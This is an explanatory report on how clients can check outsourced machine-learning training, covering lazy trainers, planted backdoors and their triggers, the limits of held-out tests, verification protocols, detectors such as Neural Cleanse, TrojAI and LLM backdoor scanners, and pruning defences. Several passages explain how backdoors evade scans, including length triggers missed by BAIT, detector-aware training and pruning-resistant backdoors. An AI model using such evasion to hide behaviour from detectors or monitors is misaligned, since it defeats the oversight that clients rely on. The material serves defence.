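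Any replay for a hosted client therefore has to happen on the provider's side. Jin and colleagues propose running it inside protected hardware that reports only whether the check passed, so the weights stay secret. The provider has to agree to this before training starts, because it must record the intermediate states during training. Without such an arrangement, a hosted client that starts getting worse answers cannot tell whether the cause is the training, the conversion or a switch to a cheaper model at the same address.

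## Judging how likely a dishonest trainer is

A trainer can interfere at every stage of the job, but it needs a reason to. The road-sign company might hire a firm that bills for work it never did, a firm that plants a backdoor on purpose, or an honest firm whose computers or staff a third party has compromised. Each has something different to gain or lose, and a check that would catch one may miss another.

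### Billing for work not done

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, use the term "lazy server" for a trainer that trains a model for less time than it claims and returns an approximate result. The trainer saves the money it would have spent on the skipped computation. Su and colleagues tested several such shortcuts, including skipping part of a batch, reusing an old correction instead of computing a new one, and computing at lower precision than the client ordered.

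A trainer that cares only about money comes out ahead on average if

S > p × L

where S is the saving, p is the chance that somebody discovers the cheating, and L is what discovery would cost the trainer. Suppose an honest run of the road-sign job costs $10,000 in computing and the trainer does a sixth of the work. It saves about $8,300. If discovery would cost it $100,000 in refunds and lost customers, the shortcut pays as long as p is below about 8.3%. With a client that only measures held-out accuracy, p could easily be lower than that, provided the missing work costs little accuracy.

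A lazy trainer saves only a little on each job, so it has to cheat often to make much money. If it cheats 100 clients and each has a 1% chance of noticing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one notices is 63%.

The client can't tell from the delivered weights how long the trainer worked. Better evidence comes from the trainer's records of what its machines were doing during the hours it billed, and from checkpoints that are missing or don't follow from one another. Even then, the client might not be able to prove intent, because an honest firm could leave a machine on a lower-precision setting by mistake.

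### Planting a backdoor

Adding a backdoor usually makes the job more work, so the trainer's reward for it has to come from outside the contract. A competitor of the client might pay for it, or the model might control access to something worth stealing, as in Chen and colleagues' example of face recognition used to secure a building. The reward could be many times the price of the training job. Su and colleagues want audited trainers to put down a deposit large enough to cover, among other things, their private benefit from cheating successfully, but only the trainer knows how large that benefit is.

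The attacker also has to get the trigger into the finished model's inputs. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, notes in its AI 100-2 guidance that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 6.6% said that third parties could reach their training data, and only 4.7% said that third parties could reach both the training data and the model's inputs.

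Those percentages understate a hired trainer's opportunity, because the client has already sent it the training data. The trainer still needs a way to submit inputs to the model, and 39.5% of the respondents said that third parties could query theirs. For the road-sign company, submitting inputs is easy because anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign.

A trainer that plants a backdoor risks more than one that skips steps. The backdoor stays in the weights, which the client may keep for years and could examine later with better tools. If somebody discovers that a yellow square makes the model read stop signs as speed limit signs, the trainer will struggle to explain it as an accident. The trainer would probably lose its business and might face prosecution.

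### An honest firm with an attacker inside

Jin and colleagues define their attacker as a "misbehaving or compromised cloud provider", and Arun and colleagues also mention compromised servers. An intruder or a disloyal employee can do much of what a malicious firm could, but the firm gains nothing and takes the blame. The threat of losing customers gives the firm a reason to secure its systems, but it doesn't deter an intruder.

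After an attack like this, the firm may well help the client investigate. It may have login records, backups and older copies of the model, although an intruder with enough access could have altered them. Jin and colleagues point out that even a provider that did everything as agreed currently has no way to prove it, particularly if it cannot show the client the weights. A firm that a client wrongly suspects has the same difficulty.

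Attackers do get into companies' machine learning systems, often for reasons unrelated to the models. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems or workflows. One respondent's organisation had been hit "pretty hard" by crypto-miners, who steal computing time to earn digital currency. Another said somebody had intercepted traffic between two workflows. Neither case involved tampering with training, but an attacker who can run programs on a training machine may also be able to tamper with the training.

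### What practitioners have seen

In the 2022 survey, 24 of the 139 respondents (17.3%) had encountered at least one circumvention. Their descriptions break down as follows:

| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning itself | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as crypto-mining | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Three of the five attacks on machine learning involved misleading inputs to a finished model, and respondents doubted that two of those were intentional. The other two of the five concerned training. One respondent mentioned only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs", without saying who retrained them.

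The other reply comes closest to describing a hired party that failed to do what its client ordered. The respondent said that a partner company's employees, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. This is a single anonymous account, and it concerns bad labels rather than a hidden trigger. But it shows an easily overlooked motive, since these workers seem to have wanted neither money nor access.

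Neither this survey nor NIST's list of real poisoning cases contains a confirmed backdoor planted by a hired trainer. In NIST's three cases, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and somebody submitted near-identical samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal so that the scanning service would misclassify them. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them, and none of the attackers had been hired to train them. The hidden branches that Protect AI reported in publicly shared models are a little closer to the client's situation, but clients download those models rather than order them.

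There is similarly little evidence of how often trainers cut corners. The lazy server in *Verde* is hypothetical, and Su and colleagues took the shortcuts themselves to test an audit. These examples show that shortcuts are possible and sometimes hard to notice, but not that any particular service takes them.

This lack of cases should reassure a client only a little, because practitioners can report only the attacks that somebody noticed. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents in 2023 how detectable they thought attacks would be, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers spread so evenly around 50 that the team judged them uninformative and dropped the question from the analysis.

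### How official guidance classes the risk

NIST sorts attackers by what they control. One category is control of the source code, which includes the training program and the libraries it uses. NIST says this control can allow a backdoor attack, particularly when a client outsources training to "a more powerful entity". It says the same of backdoors in a network's architecture and gives a cloud service as an example of such an entity.

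NIST uses the term "supply-chain model poisoning" for attacks in which a supplier delivers a poisoned model or component. One example is an attack through the randomness used in training, which can make the model worse at recognising chosen classes. NIST says it is challenging to defend against attackers who may control the training code or settings, and calls designing models that withstand such poisoning a "critical open problem".

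NIST does not estimate how often this happens. It says that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs control over the training process. That is a reasonable point about a spammer or a website owner, but a hired trainer already has this control.

Grosse and colleagues' main criticism in their 2023 paper is that researchers assume attackers can do more than is realistic. Of the 32 backdoor papers they considered, 20 assume that the attacker can alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. The team asked practitioners how much of their data came from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. The answers were usually none or a great deal, and seldom in that range. A hired trainer handles all the training data, so is not limited to altering the part that comes from public sources.

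The survey also suggests that many organisations depend on other people's training without hiring anyone to do it. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tune models that a third party trained, which exposes them to the risk that the original trainer was dishonest. Only about a quarter (24.3%) said they used no third-party models.

### Is the threat realistic?

Sceptics can point out that a large cloud company earns far more from its reputation than it could from sabotaging one customer's road-sign classifier. It has also signed contracts and operates where customers can sue. In the 2022 survey, 49.6% of respondents rated the likelihood of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high. Eight people who considered poisoning irrelevant doubted that anyone would want to attack them. One wrote that no actor would be "sufficiently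 motivated to attempt it".

An attacker may also have easier options than planting a backdoor. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers looked at 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had designed to fool it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images, rather than the optimisation methods common in research. In another study that NIST cites, researchers got a road-sign classifier to misread signs by putting black and white stickers on them, without tampering with its training. Somebody who wants cars to ignore stop signs could also cover the signs. Grosse and colleagues point out in a 2023 paper that attackers weigh costs against benefits. Planting a backdoor is a lot of extra work if a stolen password would achieve the same result.

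These arguments are good for an established provider and an ordinary customer, but weaker for the compute markets, where a client may not know whose machine is running its job. The owner of a gaming PC has little reputation to lose and, if expelled from the market, may be able to return under another name. A contract with the market company does not let the client identify who tampered with the run.

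A government could also pressure a reputable provider to sabotage a model. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly deter the provider if the state could protect it afterwards. None of the three cases on NIST's list involves government pressure, but the American intelligence agencies' research funder ran its TrojAI programme for years to find hidden backdoors, so at least one government takes such attacks seriously. A state would be unlikely to spend the effort on a typical customer, and would instead choose a model that guards something valuable or that many other organisations will use.

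The sceptics' case is weakest where it relies on reputation, which deters only cheats who expect to be caught. In the formula above, even a very large L does not help if p is close to zero. A client that looks only at held-out accuracy adds little to p, because a backdoored model can pass that test. Clients that never check rely on providers fearing discovery but give them little reason to fear it. An honest provider also cannot prove that it did the work, so it will find it hard to charge more than a lazy competitor.

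Some of the people who argue that the threat is real have a commercial interest in it being taken seriously. *Verde* has nine authors, eight of whom worked at Gensyn, which was trying to build a market for training on untrusted machines and needed a way to check the work. That interest is a reason to ask for evidence of actual cheating, which the paper does not offer, but it doesn't make the paper's description of what a trainer could do less accurate.

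### Which trainer to plan for

Neither these surveys nor NIST's guidance gives the client a usable probability that its trainer is dishonest. The client can usually estimate more reliably how much harm a backdoor would do and who could use one.

Suppose a company hires a trainer to build a model that sorts the company's own photo archive, and no outsider can add pictures to that archive. A backdoor would be nearly useless to an attacker and would do little damage. The company can reasonably plan for a trainer that does less work than it bills for, and spend only as much on checking as the missing work would be worth. It might want to check more if it hires machines from unknown operators, who have less to lose by cheating.

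The road-sign company should plan for a deliberate backdoor if its model will help to drive cars. Even if the trainer has an excellent record, one employee with access to the weights could be enough to insert one. The company would need checks that still work when the trainer's staff are trying to defeat them. NIST also advises treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the system around it to limit the harm from bad outputs. For instance, the car could compare each sign with a map that the trainer had no part in making.

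## Testing the delivered model on held-out data

The road-sign company can test the model on its 10,000 reserved photographs as soon as the weights arrive. If the model classifies 9,600 of them correctly, that is good evidence that it will be right about 96% of the time on similar photographs. The test provides almost no evidence about how the model will classify photographs of signs that somebody has prepared to trigger a backdoor.

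### What a score of 96% establishes

With a different 10,000 photographs, the score would have been slightly different. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the score is likely to be from the true accuracy, meaning the share the model would get right in an unlimited supply of similar photographs:

P(|score − true accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

Here n is the number of photographs. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and n to 10,000 gives t = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. With 95% confidence, the true accuracy is within about 1.36 percentage points of the score, between 94.6% and 97.4%.

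The 1.36-point margin holds for any model, including one from a dishonest trainer, on two conditions. First, the photographs must be a random sample of those the model will be given in use. A company that took all its photographs in summer learns only how the model performs in summer. Second, the trainer must have finished the model without any knowledge of the photographs. If the company rejects a model, tells the trainer which photographs it got wrong and then tests a revised version on the same photographs, the margin no longer applies.

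### Why a backdoored model can score the same

The case against treating the score as a certificate rests on three premises:

1. Held-out accuracy is an average over the test distribution, which is the mix of photographs from which the company drew its sample.
2. Photographs with the trigger are rare in that mix, or absent from it.
3. The trainer chose the trigger and the company does not know it, so the company cannot simply add the missing photographs.

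It follows that a clean model and a backdoored one can have the same expected score, and that the company doesn't know how to change the test to separate them. In symbols, let q be the share of photographs with the trigger, a the model's accuracy on photographs without it, and b its accuracy on photographs with it. Then

expected score = (1 − q) · a + q · b

If two models are equally accurate on photographs without the trigger, their expected test scores can differ by at most the proportion of photographs that have it. If one photograph in a million has the trigger, that difference is at most 0.0001 percentage points. The test's margin of error is 1.36 percentage points, which is 13,600 times as large.

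The next table gives the same calculation for more common triggers, with the chance that the test contains any triggered photograph at all.

| Photographs with the trigger | Expected number in 10,000 | Chance of at least one | Largest effect on the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | almost 100% | 1 point |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.1 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.01 points |
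| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.001 points |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001 points |

Even a trigger in one photograph out of 100 changes the score by less than the margin of error. But the company could notice a trigger that common by looking at the model's individual mistakes. At one in 1,000, about ten of the 400 misclassified photographs might show a similar sticker, and an employee could well spot the pattern. Such a backdoor would also keep activating by accident once the model was in use. So an attacker has good reason to choose a trigger that rarely occurs naturally. If it occurs in one photograph in a million, there is a 99% chance that the company's held-out data doesn't include it.

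Suppose the employee goes through all 400 mistakes and finds no stop sign that the model classified as a speed limit. If that mistake naturally occurs at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 photographs is (1 − r)^10,000, which drops below 5% once r is above about 3 in 10,000. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the natural rate is below 0.03%. But if cars with this model read a million signs a day, there could still be up to 300 such mistakes a day.

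The 3-in-10,000 limit also applies only to photographs that arise in the same way as those in the test set. An attacker who uses a sticker on a stop sign as the trigger controls how often it appears, and at that junction it is in view of every passing car.

Scores on benchmarks, the public test sets that people use to compare models, are also averages. Su and colleagues tested an attack that slightly shifted the corrections made during training towards a chosen behaviour. It could change the targeted predictions while leaving overall benchmark scores nearly the same.

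### Larger tests and secret tests

Testing on more photographs would force the attacker to use a rarer trigger, but it would not help against a trigger that never occurs naturally. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of photographs, so a million photographs would reduce it from 1.36 points to 0.136. Measuring accuracy to within one part in a million would take about 1.8 trillion photographs. To have a 95% chance of including even one example of a one-in-a-million trigger, the company would need about 3 million labelled photographs, which is 60 times as many as it gave the trainer.

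Keeping the test data secret prevents the model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor. A backdoored model that is accurate on ordinary inputs will pass any test the client builds from such inputs.

A client whose model is hosted by the provider cannot keep its test questions secret from the provider for long. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) addresses the related problem of certifying that a model meets various definitions of fairness. It covers both test data that only the tester has and test data that the model's maker knows in advance. It also offers a cryptographic method for testing a model that the tester can only query, while hiding both sides' sensitive data. A similar method might let a hosted client reuse its questions. The client would still get a statistic about the test data, so a trigger missing from those data would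 not affect the result.

### Accuracy by class

Separate scores for each type of sign can reveal drops in accuracy that the average hides, as with the bomb-sticker network in *BadNets*, but they are less precise because each is based on fewer photographs. If 1,000 of the company's photographs show stop signs, the margin of error for stop signs is 4.3 points. For a rare warning sign with 100 photographs, it is 13.6 points. A client with 1,000 photographs per class could easily attribute the flower-sticker network's largest drop, 3.6 points, to chance. The trainer can also check the score for each class before delivery and keep working on the model until any drop is gone.

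### Stress tests and red-teaming

The company can also run a stress test, in which it deliberately adds difficult conditions such as rain, glare, graffiti and stickers to the test photographs. Triggered photographs may be rare in ordinary data, but the company can make as many as it likes. If its list of conditions includes small yellow squares on stop signs, about ten photographs would make the yellow-square backdoor from *BadNets* obvious. The squares need not match the trigger exactly, since that network also responded to a real Post-it note.

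There are too many possible triggers to test them all. The digit images in MNIST are 28 pixels square, so a tester could try brightening each of the 784 pixels in turn, but there are 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 15.6 billion sets of four. A trigger also need not be a mark added to the image. In *Neural Trojans* it was a digit printed in a computer font, which a tester who only added marks to images would not have tried.

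Red-teaming means asking people to make the model fail in any way they can. They can follow up odd results, which a fixed list of tests doesn't allow, so they may find triggers that nobody would have put on the list. If they find nothing, the company knows only that the inputs they tried were harmless.

If testers find an input that fools the model, the cause may not be a backdoor, since stickers can fool honestly trained classifiers too. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixes those bugs, because neural networks are meant, in part, to recognise properties of inputs and treat inputs with those properties differently. The distinction matters if the company wants to accuse the trainer, but it shouldn't put the model in a car in either case.

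### Comparison with a small model trained in-house

The company may be able to afford to train a simpler network itself and use its accuracy as the minimum score. If the company's own network reaches 86% and the delivered one only 80%, the trainer has probably done a poor job or skipped some of the work. However, a backdoored model that scores 96% would still pass this test.

Comparing the two models photograph by photograph is more promising. If the company's data are clean, nothing in them would teach its own network to respond to the trainer's trigger, so that network would probably still classify a stickered stop sign as a stop sign. However, the held-out photographs contain few or no such signs, so the comparison has to continue after the model is in use. The car could run both networks and slow down when they disagree.

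The rule would cause false alarms, because a network that is right on 96% of ordinary photographs and one that is right on 86% must disagree on at least 10% of them, and could disagree on up to 18%. The company could reduce the number of false alarms by limiting the rule to cases where only one network detects a stop sign. The attacker would then need a trigger that works on both networks, and the trainer had no access to the second.

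### Proofs that a model is nearly the best possible

A client may also want to know whether 96% is a good score for its task. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a buyer offered a model with 80% accuracy on a validation set for $1,000,000. The buyer can't tell from the 80% score whether a much better model was possible.

In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) consider a company that promises to train a network for a client on its own server farm with its own high-quality data. They want the company (the prover) to convince the client (the verifier) that the result itself is good. A proof that the company ran the agreed computation would not be enough for them, because the data might be skewed or training might have gone badly.

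Their definition, PAC verification (from "probably approximately correct"), covers models that give one of two answers. Let D be the distribution of labelled examples and L(h) the probability that a model h gets an example from D wrong. Let H be a class of models, such as everything a given architecture can compute, and L(H) the lowest error that models in H can reach or approach. For a slack factor α of at least 1, a class is verifiable if there is a procedure for the two parties that meets both of these conditions, for every D in an agreed family and every ε and δ above zero:

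- Completeness: with an honest prover, the verifier accepts a model with L(h) ≤ α · L(H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: with any prover, however dishonest and however much computing power it has, the probability that the verifier accepts a model with L(h) > α · L(H) + ε is at most δ.

Goldwasser and colleagues also require that the amount of data and computing time the verifier and the honest prover need grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. This excludes procedures that quickly become impractical for larger problems.

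If the client knows that an almost perfect model exists, an ordinary held-out test is enough. The client can test the model on the order of 1/ε² examples and accept it if it gets at most a 0.9ε fraction of them wrong. Testing is harder when nobody knows L(H), the lowest possible error in the model's class. The client can easily measure the delivered model's error, L(h), but not L(H), so a model that is wrong 15% of the time could be excellent or terrible for its class.

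The prover can sometimes help by showing that every model in the class must make many mistakes. For example, suppose each rule in the class answers "yes" for numbers above some cut-off and "no" for numbers below it. Suppose also that 15% of examples are low numbers whose correct answer is "yes", and another 15% are higher numbers whose correct answer is "no". A cut-off low enough to get any of the first group right gets the whole second group wrong. Every rule is therefore wrong at least 15% of the time, so a rule with 15% error is as good as any in the class. The prover only has to point out the two groups, and the client can check their sizes with a modest random sample.

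Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for a more complicated version with d cut-offs, the client needs roughly √d examples to verify a model, while learning one takes at least on the order of d. They also construct a class for which verification takes about as many examples as learning. Later work, including *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), has added protocols for more classes of functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

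None of this is close to a usable test for a large neural network. Shafer shows that, for every class of models, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, where d is now the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. With d at a million and ε at one percentage point, √d/ε² is 10 million, while the company has 60,000 photographs in all. The 10 million is not an estimate for the road-sign job, because the theorem leaves out a constant factor and covers the worst possible distribution.

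A working protocol would still not rule out a backdoor, because both conditions concern the average error over D. Suppose the best possible model is wrong 4% of the time, and the company sets α to 1 and ε to one percentage point. The verifier may then accept any model with an error of up to 5%. If a clean model has an error of 4.5%, adding a backdoor whose trigger appears in one in a million inputs raises that to at most 4.5001%, so the verifier can correctly accept the backdoored model. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) refines the definition by separately listing the distributions on which an honest prover must succeed and those on which a dishonest one must fail. This lets a client state more precisely which data the guarantee covers, but the guarantee still concerns average error.

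### Choosing the better of two models

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, give the client two helpers instead of one. At least one helper follows the protocol, but the client doesn't know which. The client has two finished models, h₀ and h₁, and wants the more accurate one. It can look up how likely any input is, but finding the correct answer for an input is expensive. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking one prediction may require making the proteins and imaging them.

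When the client counts errors, the protocol guarantees the following for any ε and β above zero:

P(L(chosen model) ≤ (1 + ε) · the smaller of L(h₀) and L(h₁)) ≥ 1 − β

The client needs on the order of (1 + 1/ε²) · log(1/β) correct answers, or only one if the helpers can look up the rest. For measures in which some mistakes are worse than others, the factor is 3 + ε instead of 1 + ε.

The protocol concentrates on inputs where the two models disagree, since the others can't affect which is better. Disagreements may be extremely rare, so the client asks the helpers for the total probability of these inputs. One helper states the total for all inputs and for each half of them. If the overall total is false, the figure for at least one half must be false too, and the other helper says which. They keep dividing the false half this way until one input is left, which the client checks itself. With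 a million possible inputs, this takes about 20 rounds. Once the client has reliable totals, it can draw a random sample of the disagreements, get the correct answers and choose the model with fewer mistakes.

Unlike PAC verification, this guarantee has no fixed allowance for error, so the client can detect even a very rare trigger. Suppose one model is always right and the other is identical except on triggered inputs. The smaller error is zero, and (1 + ε) times zero is zero, so the client must choose the clean model with probability at least 1 − β. Every input it samples on which the models disagree will contain the trigger. This works for any trigger with nonzero probability under D.

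Two models trained separately by different people would also disagree about many ordinary photographs. If they disagree on 5% of them, only about one disagreement in 50,000 involves a one-in-a-million trigger, and the client's choice depends almost entirely on the others. The client may therefore choose the backdoored model. If a client compared the honest digit network in *BadNets* (0.50% error on clean images) with the all-to-all backdoored one (0.48%), then for any ε below about 0.04 it would have to choose the backdoored network, again with probability at least 1 − β. If both models have backdoors, the client gets the more accurate one.

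The helpers are also impractical for photographs, because in general the time they need grows exponentially with the length of the input. Nobody can look up the exact probability of a given street photograph either.

Canetti and colleagues also prove a limit for a client that has only a held-out set, meaning labelled examples drawn at random, and cannot request the answer for an input of its choice. Their proof uses two models that differ on a single input, which has probability η. One of the models is always right, and the dishonest helper behaves exactly as an honest one would if the other model were right. Until that input appears in its sample, the client cannot tell which model is right. Even with one honest helper, it needs a number of examples proportional to 1/η to choose correctly two times out of three. If the trigger is ten times rarer, the client needs ten times as many examples.

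*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) addresses the separate question of how to trust a model's answer on one particular input. If a model had to prove each answer, a wrong answer would be caught even when the input was rare. For some tasks, checking an answer is easy. If a model outputs the factors of a number, anyone can multiply them. The road-sign company has no equivalent check for "this is a speed limit sign", other than having somebody look at the photograph.

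## Inspecting and cleaning the delivered weights

Because the road-sign company has the model file, it can examine the weights as well as the model's answers. It also has far more clean, labelled photographs than most inspection methods need. Some methods search for a backdoor when the trigger is unknown, while others try to remove any backdoor without searching for it first.

### Reconstructing the trigger

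For each class, the search program Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign photographs of other classes to that class. It looks for small patches because one is enough to make a network with the yellow-square backdoor read any photograph as a speed limit sign, whereas much of the picture would have to change to get the same result from a network without a backdoor.

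The patch consists of a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern p to put there. For a class c, the program looks for the pair that minimises

average of loss(F((1 − m) · x + m · p), c) over clean photographs x, plus λ · ‖m‖

The loss is low when the network F classifies the patched photograph as c. The size of the mask is ‖m‖, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large patches. The search works much like training, except that it makes small corrections to the patch and keeps the weights fixed.

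The company then looks for a class whose patch is suspiciously small. Suppose there are seven classes, with patches of 12, 95, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 110 pixels. The median is 102, and the median distance from it is 6. Multiplying that distance by 1.48, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives about 8.9. The 12-pixel patch is 90 pixels below the median, or about 10 of these units. According to Jia and colleagues, the usual limit is 2, so the program would flag that class. The company could then use the patch, which is a rough copy of the trigger, to retrain the network to ignore the trigger.

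This works if the trigger is a small mark that sends most inputs to one class. The all-to-all backdoor in *BadNets* gave each digit its own wrong answer, so there may be no single class that stands out. If the trigger is a digit printed in a computer font, there is no patch to find. The outlier rule also needs enough classes to establish what is normal, and the road-sign networks in *BadNets* had only three.

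TABOR, a later program, assumes that the trigger is a geometric shape or symbol in a corner of the picture. It penalises patches that are large or scattered, or that cover important parts of the image. These penalties are meant to reduce false alarms, but they make the method depend even more on the attacker choosing a predictable trigger.

### Neuron activity and collections of models

NeuronInspect uses heat maps that show which parts of a picture most affect the score for each class. A backdoor should make the same spot matter across pictures, so the program looks for a class whose maps are unusual in features such as smoothness and persistence.

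The company could also list the neurons that stay inactive on all its clean photographs, since some of them may respond only to a trigger. But an inactive neuron is poor evidence that the trainer inserted a backdoor, because networks without one also have many inactive neurons. Engineers routinely remove a large share of a network's neurons to make it run faster, with little loss of accuracy.

Another approach is to train many networks, some with backdoors and some without, and then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their weights. The client runs this classifier on the delivered model. The client doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like, but must assume that its model and any backdoor in it resemble those in the collection. A client that could not afford to train one network is unlikely to train hundreds, so it would depend on a published collection.

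### When the trainer prepares for the scan

A hired trainer can train the model so that its backdoor lacks the features a detector looks for. In Jia and colleagues' most evasive setting, half of the backdoored models passed Neural Cleanse this way, even though their triggers were of the *BadNets* type, which Neural Cleanse was designed to find.

In the seven-class example, the trainer would need to increase the smallest patch for the target class from 12 pixels to about 90, which is only 1.35 units below the median and well within the limit. Jia and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse but not TABOR or NeuronInspect, which they expect to have the same weakness. They also argue that newer attacks, such as those that slightly warp the whole picture, break the assumptions of some of these detectors. Their own method compares models from several trainers, so it doesn't have to guess what a backdoor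 looks like.

### What TrojAI found

IARPA's TrojAI programme tested detectors on a much wider range of models. It began in 2020 and ran competitive rounds in which research teams had to identify the backdoored models in a set. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered sentiment analysis, question answering, object detection, reinforcement learning, malware detection and large language models.

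In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues conclude that analysing the weights is fast and works best on smaller models when a reference collection is available. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Reconstructing the trigger took much more computing but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models got larger. Neither approach transferred easily to new domains. A detector built for images often failed on language, and the teams had to do significant work each time.

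The programme also found that honest training can produce something much like a backdoor. A network may learn to associate cows with grass because its training pictures nearly always show them together, and an attacker could exploit this. A small patch that changes the network's answer therefore doesn't prove that the trainer put the weakness there.

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They write that traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

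### Scanners for language models

Reported results for some recent scanners are much better than that verdict suggests. BAIT (2025) looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed malicious sentence, each word of that sentence tends to predict the next unusually strongly, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every item in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and follows the strong predictions from there. ICLScan (2025) puts examples of a second, harmless backdoor in the prompt, because a model that already has one backdoor learns another more readily.

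In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) summarise both scanners and test self-feeding, a method that needs less computation. They give the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a coffee recipe, and feed each answer back as the next prompt. The answers drift towards the fine-tuning data and may eventually include the trigger.

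| Scanner | Backdoors in the test | Result | What the client must know or assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 153 models, six types of attack | ROC-AUC of 0.98, against about 0.61 for rival methods | The attacker wants a particular text |
| ICLScan | Triggers made of words, phrases, sentences or combinations | Precision and recall close to 100% | The type of output the attacker wants |
| Self-feeding | Six models, eleven categories of malicious behaviour | Five models detected; precision 92.0%, recall 19.2% per prompt | How to recognise a malicious answer |

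A ROC-AUC of 0.98 means that, given one backdoored and one clean model at random, the scanner rates the backdoored one as more suspicious 98% of the time. It isn't an error rate, which depends on the threshold the client sets for flagging a model. BAIT also ranked first in one of TrojAI's language-model rounds, so the programme's pessimism is presumably about attacks that such rounds did not cover.

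For self-feeding, the percentages correspond to 23 correct detections and two false alarms from 120 combinations of prompt and model. Trying more prompts helps with some models but may do nothing for others. Self-feeding never exposed one of the six models, although 20 prompts would expose a backdoored model almost 99% of the time if every prompt had the same independent 19.2% chance of success.

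A scanner can miss a backdoor that falls outside its assumptions. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, so the text itself contains nothing suspicious. The backdoor worked at least 96% of the time in the main tests, across several language models. BAIT flagged none of the models they scanned, either finding no target or producing an unrelated string. The team points out that a client who thought of this trigger could easily test for it by sending similar inputs of different lengths and looking for a sudden change.

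An inspector who knew where to look could also see the difference inside the network. In a clean model, information about the input's length faded in the later layers, but in the backdoored model it remained fully readable through the last layer.

A client can also monitor the model after delivery. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor for fine-tuned language models. In eleven test models with *BadNets*-style backdoors, it flagged every triggered prompt and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. Another monitor, set to allow 2% false alarms, flagged no triggered prompts in most of the same models. This kind of monitor only has to detect the trigger when somebody uses it, which is easier than finding it in advance.

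### Cleaning without finding anything

The company might treat every delivered model as suspect and clean it. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues began with the idea that backdoors use neurons that the normal task doesn't use. They ran clean inputs through a network, ranked the neurons in its last convolutional layer by average activity, and removed the least active first. They stopped when accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than 4%.

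Removing neurons from one layer reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for the face recogniser, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for road signs. The rates only fell this far after roughly 70% to 80% of the layer's neurons were removed. A client doesn't know the trigger, so it can't measure the attack success rate. It can only keep removing neurons until the model's accuracy suffers.

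Liu and colleagues then acted as an attacker who expects pruning, and trained networks to use the same neurons for the normal task and the backdoor. Pruning now damaged both. By the time the face backdoor stopped working, accuracy on clean faces was below 23%.

Fine-tuning on trusted data has the opposite weakness, because it corrects the weights of neurons that respond to clean examples but barely changes those that respond only to the trigger. Fine-Pruning therefore prunes first, to remove any idle neurons that hold the backdoor, and then fine-tunes, to change any neurons that the backdoor shares with the normal task. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

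| Network | Attacker prepared for pruning? | Untreated | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | No | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | Yes | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | No | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech | Yes | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Road signs | No | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Road signs | Yes | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Accuracy on clean inputs never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points and sometimes rose. The treatment took minutes on fast processors, much less time than training a large network from scratch.

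The road-sign results look worst, partly because of how Liu and colleagues measured them. This attacker wanted any wrong answer, and the success rate is the proportional drop in accuracy when the sticker is present. In *BadNets*, the accuracy of the network without a backdoor fell from 90% to 82% on stickered signs, a drop of about 9% by the same measure. So perhaps a third of the remaining 28.8% success rate comes from the sticker confusing the network, though the rest would still be unacceptable in a car.

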